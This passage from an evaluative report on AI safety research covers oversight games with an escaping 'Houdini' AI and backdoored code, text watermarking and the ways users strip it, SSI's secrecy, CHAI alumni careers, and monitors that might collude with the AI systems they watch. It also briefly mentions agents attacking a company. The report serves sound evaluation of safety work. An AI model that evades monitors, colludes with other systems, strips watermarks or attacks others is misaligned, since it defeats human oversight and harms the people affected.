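In the Debate game, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the auditor. This was because stronger attackers were more likely to write backdoors that worked, though they were no better at hiding them.

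Adding intermediate supervisors can help, but only up to a point. Suppose that in some game a Guard is an even match for a Houdini 400 general points above it, and that ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability. Supervising that Houdini directly succeeds 50% of the time. With one intermediate model halfway up, the Guard wins each of the two contests 76% of the time, but it has to win both, so the chain succeeds 58% of the time. With two intermediate models, the Guard wins each of the three contests 82% of the time, and the chain succeeds about 56% of the time.

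Engels and colleagues used the ratings from their games to estimate that a chain covering a gap of 400 general points would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The estimates were lower for larger gaps.

These figures are discouraging for anyone who plans to rely on the method, but they are less exact than they look. Votes on chatbot answers are a rough measure of intelligence. Another language model decided whether the fictional AI had escaped, and a role-played escape is very different from a real one. The debate results depend on the assumption that the two debaters would not collude against the judge. The models, which included GPT-4o, are also well behind those of 2026.

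The comparison between games is probably the more useful result, because it suggests looking for forms of oversight that favour the supervisor as both sides improve. The experiments belong between steps three and four until a separate team repeats them. The percentages for whole chains are calculated from those experiments, because no one ran a chain in which one model made the next one trustworthy.

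### Aaronson: a watermark without a paper

Aaronson worked with OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, and his main result there was a way to watermark text so that anyone with a secret key can tell that a particular model wrote it. The alternative, looking for habits typical of AI writing, is unreliable. MIT lecture notes give the example of the em dash, which is supposed to be a sign of AI authorship but is also used by many human writers.

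A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability p and then picking one at random. Aaronson's method changes only the source of the randomness. A function takes the secret key, the last few tokens and a candidate token, and returns a number r between 0 and 1. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, but someone who has it can calculate them again. The program then picks the token with the highest value of

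r^(1/p)

Suppose the text so far is "The sky was" and there are three candidates.

| Token | p | r | r^(1/p) | Score if chosen, −ln(1 − r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| overcast | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 1.61 |
| dark | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

The program writes "overcast", although "grey" was more likely. Different preceding words would give different numbers, and over many such choices the program would still choose "grey" half the time.

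The proof is short. For a token with probability p, the chance that r^(1/p) is below some value x is xᵖ. A given token i wins at x if its own value is x and all the others are lower, so its total chance of winning is

∫₀¹ pᵢ x^(pᵢ − 1) × x^(1 − pᵢ) dx = ∫₀¹ pᵢ dx = pᵢ

The second factor is x^(1 − pᵢ) because the probabilities of the other tokens add up to 1 − pᵢ.

To check a text, the detector recalculates r for every token and adds up the scores in the last column. It needs the key but not the prompt or the model's probabilities. In text written without the key, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average score is 1 per token. Watermarked text scores higher because the program tends to choose tokens with a high r. When the choice is between two equally likely tokens, the average score is 1.5 per token.

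After 100 such choices, a watermarked text would score about 150. Ordinary text would score about 100, with a standard deviation of 10, so the two are very unlikely to be confused. After 20 choices the totals would be about 30 and 20, with a standard deviation of 4.5, which is too close to support an accusation of cheating. If only one token is possible, as after "2 + 2 =", the watermark leaves no signal.

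Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that Aaronson's scheme systematically biases a model's output, in some cases noticeably. The guarantee covers only a single choice made with fresh random numbers. If the same few words come up again, the same key produces the same numbers, so the program tends to repeat its earlier choice. Christ, Gunn and Zamir later devised a version whose output nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish from ordinary output.

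A more serious problem is that users can remove the watermark. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, a blog post from August 2026, Aaronson concedes that they can do this by translating the text into French and back, or by having another model paraphrase it. They can also ask the model to put an emoji between words and then delete the emojis. Watermarking therefore works best against people who don't bother to evade it, such as students in a hurry.

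### Why OpenAI declined and Anthropic adopted a relative

Aaronson worked out the scheme in autumn 2022, and Hendrik Kirchner, a colleague at OpenAI, implemented and tested it. By Aaronson's account, OpenAI's leaders decided against releasing it, mainly because they feared customers would dislike the idea and switch to a competitor without a watermark. If every company had to use one, no company would lose customers this way. Aaronson hoped California would require watermarks, but the state's law covered only audio and visual content.

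Google DeepMind deployed SynthID-Text, a method Aaronson calls "very similar" to his own, in its Gemini models and described it in *Nature* in 2024. SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities, then runs a knockout tournament among them, using numbers derived from a secret key to pick each winner. In the version meant to preserve quality, each candidate drawn has the same chance of winning on average, so the model's probabilities stay the same. Aaronson objects that Google tightly restricted who could check a text, which made the method of little use to teachers.

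Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) states that Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text and traces this family of methods to Aaronson's 2022 proposal. It also summarises Google's tests of answer quality. Google gave some Gemini users watermarked answers and found no statistically significant difference in the rates of thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference either.

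Claude models launched on or after 2 August 2026 support the watermark, and Anthropic is working on adding it to older models, according to the company's *Machine-readable marks in Claude-generated content*. Anthropic says it is doing this because of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content. In August 2026 OpenAI was still focusing on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), although Aaronson thought it planned to watermark text too.

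Aaronson's original formula reaches step two, with a proof any reader can check. Kirchner's tests don't move it higher, because neither he nor Aaronson published a paper on them. SynthID-Text reaches step five only if the step is read generously, because a watermark marks what a model writes and isn't a method of training or testing the model. Anthropic's own technical explanation provides the evidence the scale requires, including the link to Aaronson.

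Aaronson would score zero for this work on a publication count. He says he "shirked" his duty to write a paper, and that by the time he sat down to write it, other researchers had already absorbed the idea and moved beyond it. They could do so because he had described the method in many talks, including one at Anthropic. These talks spread his research as a paper would have, although they would normally count as attention.

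However, the watermark has little to do with catastrophic risk. It helps teachers and could help expose careless propaganda, but an AI system or a criminal trying to avoid detection could remove it. SynthID-Text ranks high on the scale, but it solves a fairly ordinary problem. Aaronson's 2026 post doesn't describe any later safety research by his group in Austin, so it gives no basis for rating his work since he left OpenAI.

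### Sutskever: billions raised and nothing to read

Singh reports a total of $8 billion for Safe Superintelligence (SSI), but this figure is uncertain because SSI and Nvidia did not disclose the value of their July 2026 deal. Globes puts the total at $7 billion. The higher figure fits better with The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*, which cites an earlier total of more than $3 billion. Adding the $5 billion usually attributed to Nvidia gives just over $8 billion.

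JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that investors valued SSI at $5 billion in September 2024 and about $30 billion in early 2025. SSI then had about 20 employees, and its website held little more than a 223-word mission statement. The company discouraged staff from naming it on their LinkedIn profiles. Job candidates had to leave their phones in a cage that blocks wireless signals before entering the offices.

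Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) reported in July that SSI had no product and had given no public demonstration in two years. In late August, Globes reported that Gavin Baker, one of the investors, claimed the company would launch its first language model within days. Singh's later account of the company mentions no such model. SSI's 2025 plan was to release nothing before superintelligence, so if it launches an ordinary language model, it will have changed one of its stated goals.

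The Insider quotes Sutskever as saying the research concerns neglected aspects of how the human brain works. Globes repeats a rumour that SSI has built a model that keeps learning while people use it, by changing its own weights. Some experts told Globes that such a model should also be safer, while others doubted that SSI had made a safer AI. Continued learning could even make safety harder to establish, because the model could change after passing a safety test.

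The mission statement does not reach step one, since a stranger could not build anything from it or refute it. SSI's entry should still be "unknown" rather than zero, because its secrecy makes the absence of papers almost meaningless as evidence. Suppose an observer thinks a group is equally likely to be doing good work or getting nowhere. If a productive university group had a 5% chance of publishing nothing in two years, and an unproductive one had a 50% chance, two years without a paper would lower the probability of good work from 50% to about 9%. SSI would probably publish nothing in either case, so its silence leaves the probability at 50%.

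Other measures fail for the same reason. There are no papers to cite or give to blinded readers to assess, and it is difficult to follow the careers of staff who don't list their employer.

Sutskever arguably deserves some credit anyway. He has made important discoveries before. If his ideas would also make AI systems more capable, publishing them could help less careful companies, so secrecy might be the responsible choice. Nvidia invested only after what Exame calls "rare access" to the research, which makes it less likely that he has produced nothing. Unpublished work can also be real, since Aaronson's watermark existed as working code inside OpenAI while the public had no paper to read.

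The case against crediting unseen work is stronger. Aaronson told people how his method worked, and its value became clear because others could build on it and criticise it. A secret safety method protects only the systems of the company that has it, and SSI sells no systems, while other companies already sell very capable ones. Mistakes are also more likely to go unnoticed when only colleagues and investors can look for them. If donors or governments gave credit for unseen work, even a laboratory that had found nothing could claim it by refusing to publish.

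The Nvidia deal required SSI to show its research to outsiders, which suggests a way to judge the company without ending its secrecy. SSI expects the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Before then, it could give the same access to a few safety researchers with no stake in the company and let them publish a signed opinion on whether its methods work, without revealing how they work.

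## Following the researchers who were trained

Open Philanthropy funded CHAI largely because it hoped more people would make AI safety their career. Ten years later, enough students have left the centre for an evaluator to check whether that happened.

To follow the researchers an institute trained, an evaluator needs a list of all of them, including those who left early or changed subject. The list should give each person's first job after leaving and their current job, with the date of the information. The evaluator then decides whether the current job concerns safety, using a rule fixed in advance. Finally, the evaluator finds out what each person worked on before arriving, because an institute that admits only committed safety researchers will turn out safety researchers even if it teaches them nothing.

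### Compiling the list

The obvious place to start is CHAI's website, where the *Our People* page listed 22 alumni in September 2026, 15 of them former doctoral students. The page left out Andrea Bajcsy, whom Russell had named as one of the four people who finished doctorates in 2022–23. It also left out Andreea Bobu, who was first author on a prize-winning paper that Russell's 2020 report counts among CHAI's outputs. If the paper counts as CHAI's work, CHAI arguably helped to train her.

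The page is also out of date. It still lists Hanlin Zhu and Niklas Lauffer as current students, but BAIR (2026), the Berkeley AI lab that houses CHAI, names both among that year's graduates. Seven more of the "current" students started in 2019 or 2020, so some have probably left too. One former staff member's entry gives two different current employers.

The annual reports also need checking. In 2022 Russell wrote that six CHAI students had completed doctorates and accepted jobs, one of them at Oregon State University. Karthika Mohan took the Oregon State job, and CHAI (2021) describes Mohan as a postdoc. Only five of the six were therefore new doctorates.

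The total comes to 20 former doctoral students after adding Bajcsy, Zhu and Lauffer to the 15, along with Paria Rashidinejad and Scott Emmons, whom CHAI lists under other headings. Two of the 20, Lawrence Chan and Daniel Filan, have jobs in AI safety, but their entries still describe them as working on their doctorates. A count of completed degrees could therefore miss two of CHAI's successes. People who left for unrelated work are more likely to be missing altogether, since neither they nor CHAI has much reason to keep their entries current.

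### Eight careers

Russell's 2020 report singled out four students as likely to make "substantial contributions" to making AI safe. The table adds the four who finished in 2022–23.

| Person | First job after the doctorate | Latest job on record | Route into AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | Assistant professor, Stanford | The same | Worked with Anca Dragan while in another Berkeley lab |
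| Jaime Fernández Fisac | Research scientist, Waymo | Assistant professor, Princeton | Attended Russell's 2016 course |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Research scientist, Facebook (planned for one year) | Assistant professor, MIT | Moved towards safety during his doctorate |
| Rohin Shah | Research scientist, DeepMind | The same, on a safety team | Convinced before he joined CHAI |
| Adam Gleave | Founder, FAR.ai | The same | Not stated |
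| Michael Dennis | DeepMind | Researcher, Google DeepMind | Came from theoretical computer science |
| Paria Rashidinejad | Postdoc, BAIR | Postdoc with Russell | Not stated |
| Andrea Bajcsy | Professor, Carnegie Mellon | The same, as of 2023 | Not stated |

Three of the four chosen in 2020 clearly still work on safety. Fernández Fisac co-wrote the 2026 paper that uses the toy-block example, and its remedy develops an idea he had worked on as a student at CHAI. Hadfield-Menell now trains safety researchers. ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors* lists Stephen Casper, a former CHAI intern who works on understanding and auditing AI systems, as one of his doctoral students. Shah is on DeepMind's technical safety team. As a student, he started a weekly newsletter whose writers had summarised almost 1,500 technical papers on AI safety by September 2020.

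Sadigh is harder to classify. In his report, Russell counts 33 of the 44 papers she had written since July 2016 as directly related to CHAI's goals, but that count is generous. One of his four main examples is about traffic jams on roads that human drivers share with autonomous cars. He included it because many uncoordinated AI systems might one day interact disastrously. Several students in her research group, Stanford ILIAD, list robot learning or reinforcement learning as interests in profiles the group has published. Her own work on safe interaction between people and robots is plainly useful, but its connection to catastrophic risk is indirect.

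Russell's prediction has held up well, but he made it after all four had accepted good jobs. It also isn't evidence about the students he didn't mention.

Among the later four, Gleave has the clearest record. He founded FAR.ai and continued the work on Go programs there. Dennis designs methods that automatically generate training environments for AI systems. According to CHAI's page, these could help guarantee how a system will behave in new situations, but they are also meant to make learning more efficient. There is too little public information to tell how much of Rashidinejad's or Bajcsy's current research is about safety.

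### Where the twenty work

The next table covers all 20. People count as clearly in AI safety if their employer exists to work on it, or if their team, stated interests or recent research is about it.

| Employer | People | Share | Clearly in safety | Related or unclear | Apparently other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 8 | 40% | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Universities | 5 | 25% | 2 | 3 | 0 |
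| Independent safety organisations | 5 | 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Other companies | 2 | 10% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 20 | 100% | 10 | 8 | 2 |

Of the eight at frontier developers, four are at Google DeepMind (Shah, Emmons, Dennis and Lauffer), three are at OpenAI (Zhu, Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins), and Smitha Milli is at Meta. Toyer is on OpenAI's model safety team. Lauffer's doctoral research was on AI safety, but he counts as unclear because BAIR names only his new employer. Milli is also a borderline case, because she studies the social effects of systems such as Twitter's ranking algorithm, which is work on harm from AI but not obviously on catastrophe.

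Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. Chan evaluates language models at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Filan is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Vael Gates works with Gleave at FAR.ai as head of community. So not all ten people in the "clearly" column are doing research, although running a training programme may help the field just as much.

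At least half of the 20 work on safety, and up to 90% do if all the unclear cases are counted. Even half is far above the norm for Berkeley. BAIR's 2026 list has 37 graduates, and Lauffer is the only one whose research description includes the words "AI safety". A few others study harms from language models or the safety of autonomous vehicles. The comparison is rough because the descriptions are short and cover only one year.

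Counting everyone on CHAI's alumni page lowers the share who are clearly in safety to 11 out of 27. The seven people this adds are former postdocs, fellows, engineers, staff and an undergraduate, and only one of them, Alex Turner of Google DeepMind's alignment team, is clearly in safety.

The table omits Dragan because she was already a professor when CHAI opened. She co-taught Russell's 2016 course and was one of the centre's leading researchers from the start. In 2024 she took charge of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, though CHAI's page still mentions only her post at Berkeley. Her move is better evidence that CHAI chose its faculty well than that it trained researchers.

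### Changed by the institute, or merely attracted

Selection alone could explain the high share in safety work. Shah joined CHAI in the fourth year of his doctorate, after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important. Filan had already worked on a paper about AI systems that rewrite their own goals. Several of the current doctoral students first came as interns, which let both sides check that they suited each other. Russell reported in 2020 that a growing number of applicants to Berkeley's AI programme were naming CHAI in their statements.

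The best evidence of training comes from Fernández Fisac and Hadfield-Menell. Both started their doctorates in 2013, before CHAI existed. CHAI's *Spotlights* describes Hadfield-Menell's research as having turned towards safety at Berkeley, and Fernández Fisac's interest began with Russell's course. But both the course and Hadfield-Menell's paper on assistance games came before CHAI opened. Russell's teaching probably changed both careers, and it might have done so even if he had not founded CHAI.

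The centre may still have helped to keep them in the field. It gave students two weekly seminars, which Fernández Fisac attended regularly, and peers and supervisors who took the subject seriously. Students can easily drop an unusual interest if nobody nearby shares it. This support is a benefit that a list of jobs can't measure.

A better test would compare CHAI's students with equally strong applicants who wanted to join but went elsewhere. If half of CHAI's students and 40% of the comparison group ended up in safety, the centre would have added about ten percentage points, or two people out of 20, even though its alumni page would show ten people in safety. Berkeley's admissions records could provide the names, and most of the careers would be easy to look up.

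Attracting people has some value. Without CHAI, some applicants who cared about safety might have found no one to supervise work on it and written a thesis on something else. But in that case the benefit comes from offering places, and a less famous professor with the same funding could have offered them too.

### What the workshop figures show

CHAI also tries to influence researchers it doesn't train, mainly through its annual workshop. The fivefold growth in attendance between 2017 and 2020 is weak evidence of influence, because the largest jump, from 90 people to 150, came when the 2020 workshop moved online and attendees no longer had to pay for flights. The 2021 workshop, also online, drew slightly more than 150.

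The survey of the 2020 participants matters more. Just over half reported significant changes to their work, but Russell doesn't give the wording of the question or the number of replies. If all 150 participants replied, at least 76 reported a change. If only 60 replied, about 31 did, a fifth of those who attended, and the effect on the other 90 would be unknown.

A complete set of replies would still leave the main problem, which is that researchers often change their plans anyway. They finish projects, move jobs and read papers, and in 2020 many also faced a pandemic. Someone who attended a workshop in the same months may sincerely credit it with a change that had other causes. The survey can't show how many similar researchers who stayed away would also have reported a significant change. If 40% would have, the workshop's effect would be closer to ten percentage points than to fifty. If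 only 5% would have, the workshop would be one of the most cost-effective things CHAI has done.

The figure shows that many guests said the workshop was valuable, which counts against the suspicion that they came only to be seen. CHAI could have learned more by asking each guest to name a project they had started or dropped, then checking two years later whether any papers had appeared. It could also have asked the same questions of people who accepted an invitation but had to cancel, since they were probably as interested in the subject as those who came.

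### Who gets the credit

Students usually have more than one adviser, so an institute that takes full credit for them will overstate its part. CHAI and BAIR name the doctoral advisers of ten of the 20. If credit for each student is split equally among their advisers, Russell gets 5.3 of the ten. Hadfield-Menell adds a third to Russell's total, because Dragan and Pieter Abbeel also advised him. Watkins and Gates add nothing, because Russell advised neither. CHAI as a whole gets 8.5, because most of the other advisers also belonged to it.

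The gap between 5.3 and 8.5 could count for or against Russell. His colleagues did much of the training, and some of them would have supervised students in Berkeley's AI lab anyway. But he may have persuaded them to steer those students towards safety, and equal division gives him no credit for that. It also leaves out everyone who taught the students before Berkeley.

An institute can also take credit for the same researcher twice. Erdem Bıyık did his doctorate with Sadigh at Stanford, came to CHAI as a postdoc with Russell and Dragan, and then became a professor at the University of Southern California. CHAI could count him both as its own alumnus and as a success of its alumna Sadigh, but an evaluator should count him only once.

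### Does training safety researchers speed up AI?

Critics of institutes like CHAI worry that these institutes also supply talent to the companies whose products they fear. The records partly support this. Zhu, whom Russell co-advised, worked to understand and improve reasoning in large language models and has joined OpenAI. Part of Lauffer's research makes it easier to train AI agents for long tasks. Hendrycks, who now works entirely on safety, was the lead author of *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, a test of general knowledge that developers later used to show how capable their models were.

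The usual reply is that such people would have worked on AI anyway. This is convincing for Zhu, who arrived with an interest in machine-learning theory and could have found another supervisor in the same building. OpenAI could easily have hired someone similar. The reply is weaker for people who came from other subjects. Shah started out in programming languages and Dennis in theoretical computer science, so CHAI may have added both to the supply of AI researchers. Shah went into safety, but it is hard to tell whether Dennis's work was a gain for safety, because his methods may serve other purposes too.

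Another reply is that somebody has to do safety work inside the companies, since outsiders can't change how a frontier model is trained. This justifies the jobs held by Shah, Toyer and Emmons, but not every job at a frontier developer. So far, the damage from CHAI's graduates looks small compared with the number of capability researchers Berkeley produces without CHAI's help. The risk would be greater for an institute that recruited heavily from outside AI and lost track of what its graduates did.

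### LawZero's ready-made staff

LawZero is too young to have trained many people. Most of its researchers trained elsewhere, some of them partly at CHAI. Michael Cohen, listed second on the 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, is a postdoc with Russell. Two of his co-authors, Sören Mindermann and Oliver Richardson, are former CHAI interns. If LawZero's work succeeds, CHAI will deserve a small share of the credit.

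For LawZero, then, it would be useful to know what its researchers would otherwise be doing. Hiring someone from another safety group helps only if they do better work at LawZero. Hiring someone who would otherwise have made commercial models more capable is a clearer gain. LawZero plans to recruit many more people with its Canadian and German money, and it could ask each of them on arrival what they were working on before and which other offers they turned down. Such answers are hard to reconstruct ten years later, as CHAI's records show.

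## Checking whether frontier developers use the work

Companies' publications about their own methods are better evidence that they use an institute's research than their hiring of its graduates. Google DeepMind or OpenAI can hire a graduate without using anything the institute discovered. The publications show that at least one frontier developer reads CHAI's papers, but not that any released model depends on assistance games or on LawZero's methods.

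### Four grades of influence

A footnote and a binding company rule can both count as influence, so it helps to separate influence into four grades. Evidence for the third grade often comes from a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests.

| Grade | Evidence needed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cited in a company's safety document | The reference, and the sentence it supports | Whether anyone at the company used the work |
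| 2. Adapted in the company's research | A company paper or code that names the work as a starting point and explains the changes | Whether the method reached a product |
| 3. Used in training or testing a released model | A system card or technical report that names both the method and the model | Whether the method made the model safer |
| 4. Required by the company's safety policy | A published commitment to apply the method before training or release | Whether the company keeps the commitment |

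The third grade meets step five of the scale for research results. The fourth meets it only if the company follows its own policy.

An organization can reach the fourth grade without a famous founder. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. Such a policy sets out how a company will keep the risks of its most advanced models acceptable. The first policy began as a pilot that September, and twelve existed when METR wrote the document. Because METR is describing its own influence, an evaluator should also check whether the policies mention METR.

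Scientists can also influence a company through laws and standards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its definition of the models it covers from Californian and European law, and lists the ISO 42001 standard among the influences on its approach. A scientist who helped write such a law or standard could change what OpenAI does even if OpenAI never cites their work.

Similar methods can have separate origins, and a common error is to assume that one was borrowed from the other. LawZero's guardrail relies on an estimated probability of harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, recommends monitoring models with classifiers that give harm a probability score. But the plan also cites Llama Guard, a 2023 system that uses a language model to screen another model's inputs and outputs, so screening for harm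 was an established idea before Bengio began the work that led to LawZero.

To show that a developer's method came from an institute's research, an evaluator needs to establish that the research came first and find a plausible route between the two, such as a citation, shared code or a researcher who changed jobs. The case is stronger if the method shares a feature that was unusual when the research appeared. For LawZero, that feature would be a monitor whose training ignores the consequences of its answers. A monitor that produces a harm score is too common to be evidence of a link.

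### A search of Google DeepMind's safety plan

A search is reproducible only if the evaluator writes down the search terms before opening the documents. These terms would include the six scientists' surnames, their main co-authors, the names of their institutes, and phrases such as "assistance game" and "Scientist AI". For each match, the evaluator copies the sentence containing the citation and notes what the work is cited for.

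DeepMind's plan is a good place to start because it has hundreds of references and explains why the company favours some methods over others. It cites at least eight relevant works by CHAI researchers or Tegmark.

| Cited work | Authors from the cases | Connection to the plan's own team |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance games (2016) | Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel, Dragan | Dragan is an author of the plan |
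| Opponents trained to exploit a program's weaknesses (2019) | Gleave, Dennis, Levine, Russell | Dennis commented on a draft |
| Many kinds of human behaviour as evidence of goals (2020) | Milli, Dragan | Dragan is an author of the plan |
| Automatically generated training environments (2020) | Dennis, Russell, Critch, Levine | Dennis commented on a draft |
| ARCHES, the survey of research on existential safety (2020) | Critch | None |
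| Probes for truth and falsehood (2023) | Tegmark | None |
| Images that take control of a model (2024) | Russell, Emmons | Emmons is an author of the plan |
| AI systems with guaranteed safety (2024) | Russell, Bengio, Tegmark | None |

Some search matches don't count. A search for "Bengio" also returns E. Bengio, a different researcher. Searches for "Hinton" and "Sutskever" return AlexNet and other papers that predate Hinton's departure from Google and the founding of SSI. The plan also cites two international reports on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio, but both appeared before LawZero opened and neither presents LawZero's methods.

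Seven of the eight works have an author from CHAI. Three of the seven share an author with the plan, and Dennis co-wrote two more. Shah, the plan's first author, is a CHAI graduate. The citations are therefore poor evidence that outsiders judged CHAI's work valuable, but better evidence that people who moved from Berkeley to DeepMind took their ideas with them, which is one way a training centre is supposed to have influence.

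Shah and colleagues cite the other two works from CHAI when discussing what the plan excludes or postpones. They cite ARCHES when they classify failures involving many people and AI systems as "structural risks", which the plan does not cover. They cite the paper on guaranteed safety for the idea of proving that a system will never do a particular thing. They list this idea among speculative approaches and note that such proofs currently work only for small neural networks, though proofs about parts of larger systems might be attainable.

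The plan omits several works that are prominent in these scientists' records. It cites neither the off-switch game nor inverse reward design, and it cites Tegmark's work on truth probes but not his better-known work on maps inside language models. It also omits the Scientist AI proposal of February 2025. DeepMind could have included the proposal, since the plan appeared that April and cites an essay consulted in mid-March. But two months is a short time for a new idea to enter a company's plan, so the omission is only weak evidence of what DeepMind thought of it.

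The search puts CHAI firmly at the first grade. It can't put any work at the third, because the plan describes an approach and does not record how DeepMind trained a particular model. One company's plan also can't show what Anthropic or OpenAI uses. The next step is to search for the same terms in all three companies' system cards, which describe individual models.

### Where training from human feedback came from

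One could claim much more influence for Russell. If reinforcement learning from human feedback derives from his work, he has influenced almost every chatbot on the market.

Russell proposed learning rewards from behaviour in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. A person's actions usually fit more than one reward function, so the algorithm needs a further rule for choosing among them. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes no action better than another.

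Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked mainly at OpenAI and DeepMind. They wanted to train programs to do things that people can recognise but can't easily describe or demonstrate. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The program acts, trying to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
2. A person watches pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, and picks the better one in each pair.
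3. A neural network adjusts its reward predictions to fit the person's choices.

The third step assumes that the person is more likely to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted totals for the two clips, then

P(person prefers clip 1) = e^(R₁) ÷ (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

For totals of 2 and 1, this gives 73%. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the figure to 71%.

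With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks without access to the true score. Results on seven Atari games were mixed. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

Christiano and colleagues are unusually explicit about their sources. They write that their algorithm takes the same basic approach as work by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for preferences closely follows a 2012 paper by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. The formula they use for comparisons dates from 1952. They cite Ng and Russell for learning from demonstrations, but explain that this method doesn't suit their problem because a person can't easily demonstrate how to control a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's.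 They do not cite Russell's 1998 paper.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" cites the 2016 paper on assistance games as related work, not as the source of its method. It says the work could be seen as a special case of the framework, in which the human may do nothing except state preferences. Anyone arguing that the method came from assistance games would start with this citation, but the algorithm would be exactly the same without it. Christiano, the paper's first author, had also written about "approval directed agents" in 2014, so he was already thinking about machines guided by human judgement before assistance games existed.

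| | Inverse reinforcement learning (2000) | Assistance games (2016) | Human feedback (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of what people want | Demonstrations | Anything the person does, including deliberate teaching | Choices between pairs of clips |
| The person's role | Expert to be observed | Partner in the same task | Judge |
| Doubt about the reward | The program settles on one reward function | The machine takes its doubt into account when it acts | Doubt helps choose which clips to show, but the program acts on an average prediction |

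The last row matters most for safety. In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it is unsure what the person wants. Christiano's team trained several reward predictors and showed people the clips on which the predictors disagreed most, so the system measured uncertainty about the reward. But the program that chose actions maximized the average predicted reward, so it had no incentive to hesitate or to accept being switched off.

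One of their experiments illustrates the difference. They collected all the comparisons at the start of training, using a computer in place of the person to pick the better clip by the game's true score. The program sometimes learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, so rallies went on endlessly. It was pursuing an incomplete objective as if it were complete, as Russell had warned machines would. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback throughout training. In an assistance game, the machine would instead treat its objective as uncertain.

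Russell did influence the paper's introduction, which cites his 2016 article in *Scientific American*, alongside two other works, for the worry that an AI system's objectives might not match human values. A magazine article would normally count as attention, but this one helped to justify technical research, even though it did not supply the method.

Later work built on Christiano's paper. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which shares three authors with it, cites it and sets out a wider research programme. By 2022, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were training language models with human feedback.

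Russell therefore deserves credit for helping to start the study of how machines can learn rewards from people, but not for the particular method that companies adopted. CHAI deserves less credit, because Russell's two early papers came out at least sixteen years before it opened. Even proof that the companies' method derived directly from those papers would not help in judging whether founding the centre was worthwhile.

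Assistance games themselves have hardly entered practice. The nearest thing in DeepMind's plan is a recommendation by Shah and colleagues to train models "with a safety margin", for example by having them consult a person when they are uncertain. This idea could plausibly have come from assistance games, since Dragan helped to invent them and Shah trained at CHAI. But it is also an obvious precaution that an engineer could think of without any theory. Even if it did come from assistance games, it counts as adaptation in a research plan, the second grade. No public document described here shows a developer using an assistance game to train a released model.

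### LawZero and the companies

By late 2026, no frontier developer had publicly reported testing or adopting LawZero's methods, partly because there was little to test. Be Giant reports that LawZero will demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that it hopes will monitor systems such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. This doesn't mean that either company has agreed to the monitoring.

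Catherine Saine, LawZero's vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that she could imagine working with companies including Cohere, a Canadian developer, to build LawZero's method into their systems. She said the technology could be used in several ways, and that LawZero might eventually produce a new model. A partnership with Cohere would count as real use of the work, but probably not as use by a frontier developer, because Cohere's models are not usually ranked among the most capable.

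LawZero's experiments on Llama and Qwen models do not show that Meta or Alibaba was involved, because both companies publish the models' weights and anyone can run them without the companies' help. There is no sign that either company has studied LawZero's models.

Developers can also agree with a scientist about the danger without agreeing about the remedy. Bengio wrote in October 2026 that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had given speeches very similar to his own at the UN Security Council, but both men could share his fears without thinking Scientist AI will work.

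The companies may have tried some of this work in private, much as OpenAI tested Aaronson's watermark without releasing it. They have a use for better monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, describes urgent work to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training.

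DeepMind's plan also acknowledges a problem that LawZero would solve if it succeeded in building a strong, trustworthy monitor. A monitor might collude with the system it watches, and one remedy Shah and colleagues describe is to use only weaker models that people already trust. But a weak monitor may miss what a stronger system is doing. Bengio, quoted in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, argues that a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it watches.

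Shah and colleagues also suggest that evidence about training could support a future safety case. If developers could show that training doesn't reward a model for seeking power or avoiding shutdown, they could rely less on other arguments. LawZero's July 2026 paper attempts a theoretical argument of this kind, but DeepMind's plan calls for empirical evidence, which LawZero does not yet have.

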